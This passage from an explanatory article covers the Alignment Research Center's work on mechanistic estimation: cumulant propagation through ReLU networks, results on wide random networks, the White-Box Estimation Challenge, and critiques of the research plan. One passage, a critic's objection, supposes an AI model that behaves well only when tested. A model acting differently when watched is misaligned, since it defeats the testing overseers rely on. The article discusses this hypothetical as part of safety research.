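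Another possibility is that only the first ten bits matter, and that the circuit happens to return 1 in 502 of the 1,024 cases. The explanation should then state that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but not mention 502. A thousand coin flips often miss an even split by this much, so the difference needs no explanation. The estimator has to run all 1,024 cases to get the count.

If the estimator has time for only 512 cases, it counts their results and assumes that half of the others return 1. Its typical error is then 0.011 if the outputs behave like coin flips, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. After all 1,024 cases its error is zero, while 1,024 random samples still give a typical error of 0.016. In this example the structure makes the problem smaller, and the randomness that remains takes computing time to resolve.

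If an estimator still does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the explanation was incomplete. This makes the principle hard to refute, although the limit on the explanation's length gives it some content. ARC also conjectured a stronger version, which turned out to be false. The squared error of sampling falls like 1/m after m samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. ARC conjectured that mechanistic estimators could always make the corresponding total finite, a logarithmic improvement. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is true for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula of a standard type. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which only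 requires estimators to match sampling.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main algorithm for networks tracks the cumulants of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second is its variance. The joint second cumulant of two quantities is their covariance, and higher joint cumulants measure dependence among three or more quantities at once. A joint cumulant is zero if its quantities split into two independent groups, so setting an unknown one to zero is a presumption of independence. For normally distributed quantities, all cumulants above the second are zero.

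In outline, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Start with independent, normally distributed inputs. Each has variance 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. Carry the cumulants through the weight matrix. This step is exact for those the algorithm keeps, because a cumulant of weighted sums is a weighted sum of cumulants. For example, a covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ.
3. Estimate the cumulants after the ReLU. The algorithm treats the values before the ReLU as normally distributed and adds corrections for any higher cumulants it has kept.
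4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, then return the estimated mean of the output.

A layer of n neurons has about nᵈ joint cumulants of order d. To stay within its time limit, the algorithm keeps only those up to the largest order d for which nᵈ is below 1/ε².

A small example shows how each level of detail changes the estimate. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

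h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

We want to find the average of y. Both hidden neurons receive a normally distributed input with variance 1, so each neuron's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Their difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s averages 0.399s, so we only still need the standard deviation of h₁ − h₂.

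If h₁ and h₂ were independent, the variance of the difference would be 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, which gives an estimate of 0.329 for the average of y. But both neurons depend on x₁, and their covariance is 0.180. Subtracting it twice leaves a variance of 0.322 and lowers the estimate to 0.227. The difference is also not normally distributed, because both neurons are off 35 per cent of the time, making it exactly zero. The fourth cumulant of the difference, divided by the square of the variance, is 2.13, so the first-order correction multiplies the estimate by 1 − 2.13/24.

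| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated average of y |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 |
| Also the covariance | 0.227 |
| Also the fourth cumulant | 0.206 |
| Everything (exact value) | 0.178 |

Two neurons are an unfavourable case. In a wide layer with random weights, each neuron sums many small contributions, so its input is much closer to normally distributed and the higher cumulants matter less.

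### Results for wide random networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents a proof and experiments on ReLU networks with n neurons per layer. The weights are independent and normally distributed with variance 2/n, a standard choice at the start of training. For a fixed depth and an error of about ε, sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs multiplies vectors by n × n matrices. The Center's algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of order n, provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².

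The theorem does not specify how wide a network must be before the advantage appears, so ARC tested networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers. Its best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget. In some cases they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. But they often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

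The advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event with probability far below 1/N. With about the same number of operations as sampling, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30 per cent. ARC also used these estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but not better than ordinary training.

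### Depth and the estimation challenge

The theorem holds the depth fixed, and the computation the algorithm needs grows faster with depth than the computation sampling needs. Matching sampling remained an open problem for random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited others to improve the algorithms. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average activations within a fixed limit on computation, and they were allowed to use sampling.

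According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, variations of sampling tended to perform best in Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers of width 256. The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to give cumulant methods a better chance. The official ranking depends on a final private test with new networks, so public leaderboard scores are provisional.

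In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) investigated what went wrong in the deeper networks. A version of ARC's algorithm that kept only means and covariances had about 39 times the squared error of Henry's own sampling method. But when Henry gave the last layer the true means and covariances of the layer before, the error of that single step was small, and the error of the full 32-step chain was 52 times as large.

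Henry then replaced one kind of statistic at every layer with its true value. Using the true means reduced the squared error from 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Using the true covariances instead raised it to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, because errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling errors in the means. A more accurate formula for one layer can therefore make the final estimate worse.

Results differed on the wider, shallower networks of Phase 2. In September, *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, described an estimator that also tracks third cumulants. A layer of 1,024 neurons has about a billion of them, so the estimator stores them in compressed form. Its squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for ARC's covariance method. 504aldo reports that the estimator has about a 200-fold advantage over pure sampling after adjusting for compute. It ranked around tenth on the public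 leaderboard.

Part of this accuracy came from constants fitted to eight sample networks. One set of constants is used to approximate most of the fourth cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, which roughly halved the error. 504aldo does not know why the approximation works. The Alignment Research Center says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on fitted constants. Measuring a constant on some networks does not explain why it holds, and the constant may fail for networks of a different kind.

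### Why trained networks are harder

Training can create the dependence that cumulant propagation leaves out. In the earlier example with two random bits a and b and their product c = ab, all the covariances are zero, but the joint third cumulant is 1. If c were the product of nine independent bits, the only non-zero joint cumulant of distinct variables would be the one involving all ten. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. In a random network, dropping the joint cumulants of all these sets does little harm, but a trained network may depend on a few of them, and the estimator would need a way to identify those few.

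ARC has studied a case between the two, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. For the least favourable output weights, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC plans to supply the important coefficients as part of the explanation and then add up their contributions. By November 2025 it had made substantial progress but had not finished.

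*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on trained transformer language models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token first, for tokens with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimators had enough computing time for about 100,000 runs of the model.

ARC's best method that used the models' internals split the final activation for each input into two parts. ARC assumed the parts were independent and combined the first part from every input with the second part from every other. This turns 100,000 runs into ten billion artificial activations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for the choice. ARC had picked the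 two parts to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. In the example with bits, c is uncorrelated with a and with b, but a and b together determine c.

### Weights as a typical draw

Cumulant propagation works for weights that are typical draws from a normal distribution. For trained networks, one proposal is that the explanation could describe a more structured distribution from which the network's weights would be a typical draw. The estimator would then treat whatever that distribution doesn't specify as random.

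The idea comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. A string can have high complexity without rich structure, since "a million coin flips" describes everything of interest about the second string.

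Sophistication measures only the structured part. A program can describe a set S that contains x instead of printing x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such program whose set is small enough for x to be a typical member. More exactly, the program's length plus log₂|S|, the number of bits needed to identify x within S, must be close to K(x). Both the string of zeros and the coin flips have low sophistication, because a very short program describes a suitable set for each.

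The thinned bipartite graph from the beginning, with 1,000 vertices, falls between these cases. If the division into halves is arbitrary, it takes about 1,000 bits to specify. These bits define the set of all graphs whose edges run only between the halves, and another 250,000 bits select one graph from the set. So the complexity is about 251,000 bits and the sophistication about 1,000. This matches the earlier split into two rectangles and a table of coin flips, but nobody had to choose rectangles as the basic pieces in advance, because any program can describe the structure.

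The drawback of this generality is that no algorithm can compute either quantity for every string. Versions that limit the programs' running time are computable, including the split of information by Finzi and colleagues. Running time matters for networks too. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine its weights. Together they form a very short description of the weights, but using it means repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

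The proposal may not work in this form. ARC points out that a network could begin by putting its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A compressed description of the weights might then not help with the result.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

A short explanation can exist and still be hard to find. Cryptographers generally believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can extract anything from its code beyond the program's behavior. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, while the structure is forming. In this version of the matching sampling principle, the algorithm that writes the explanation can use the random choices made in training and about as much computing time as training takes.

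David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left with strong doubts about this plan. His main doubt concerned facts that a network learns from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world that nothing inside the network explains, so anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if they may also accept as a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever someone tests it, they will miss a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to accept without explanation.

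A related objection was that the search for explanations could waste effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might rediscover gravity, which the model does not know, and run out of time before it reached anything relevant to safety. Matolcsi also asked how an explanation drawn from the weights could account for a model that uses the internet, and doubted that anyone could create a formal language for heuristic arguments.

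A researcher at ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about the source of the data. For example, if a chess program wins far less often after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to deduce the size of the drop more accurately than one could measure it by playing out games. ARC also no longer needs to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should cover all the structure, and the estimator handles unstructured details by using more computing time, as it did with the 1,024 cases.

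In principle, the reply answers the objection about effort, and it also makes failure easier to recognize. If ARC's methods cannot explain a network that works entirely inside a computer, ARC can no longer blame facts about the world. For real data, the line that worried Matolcsi now falls between the model and its environment. ARC hopes to describe the environment with the simplest possible facts, because it considers "this model always behaves well" to be about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher conceded that this part had received less attention.

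The new plan also requires more than the old one, and ARC has little evidence yet that it can work. ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and passing it to an estimator. It says good toy examples would be a "huge win" and continued failure a "huge red flag". The success with random networks is not evidence that the new plan can work, because estimators for random networks need no explanation.

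### Explanations that people need not understand

Most interpretability researchers look for a partial account that a person can follow, such as a named feature or an algorithm that adds numbers on a circle. ARC wants a complete account that an algorithm can use. It expects the structure of most networks to be too complicated for people to understand, and it accepts explanations that are as large and as hard to read as the network.

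The two aims need different tests. A named feature can be easy to understand and still fail to predict what the network does, as the experiments with random dictionaries suggested. An explanation for an estimator doesn't need named features, and its value is the accuracy it adds for a given amount of computation. Hilton suggests that this measure could define mechanistic interpretability. Compact proofs use a similar measure but must allow for the worst case, whereas ARC's estimators assume that unexplained errors are independent and mostly cancel.

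This standard does not help someone who wants to know why a network behaves as it does. An estimator might use an explanation with a trillion parameters to correctly estimate the probability of a disastrous failure at 10⁻¹⁸. A person could check its estimates against samples for common events, but would have to trust the method for rare ones.
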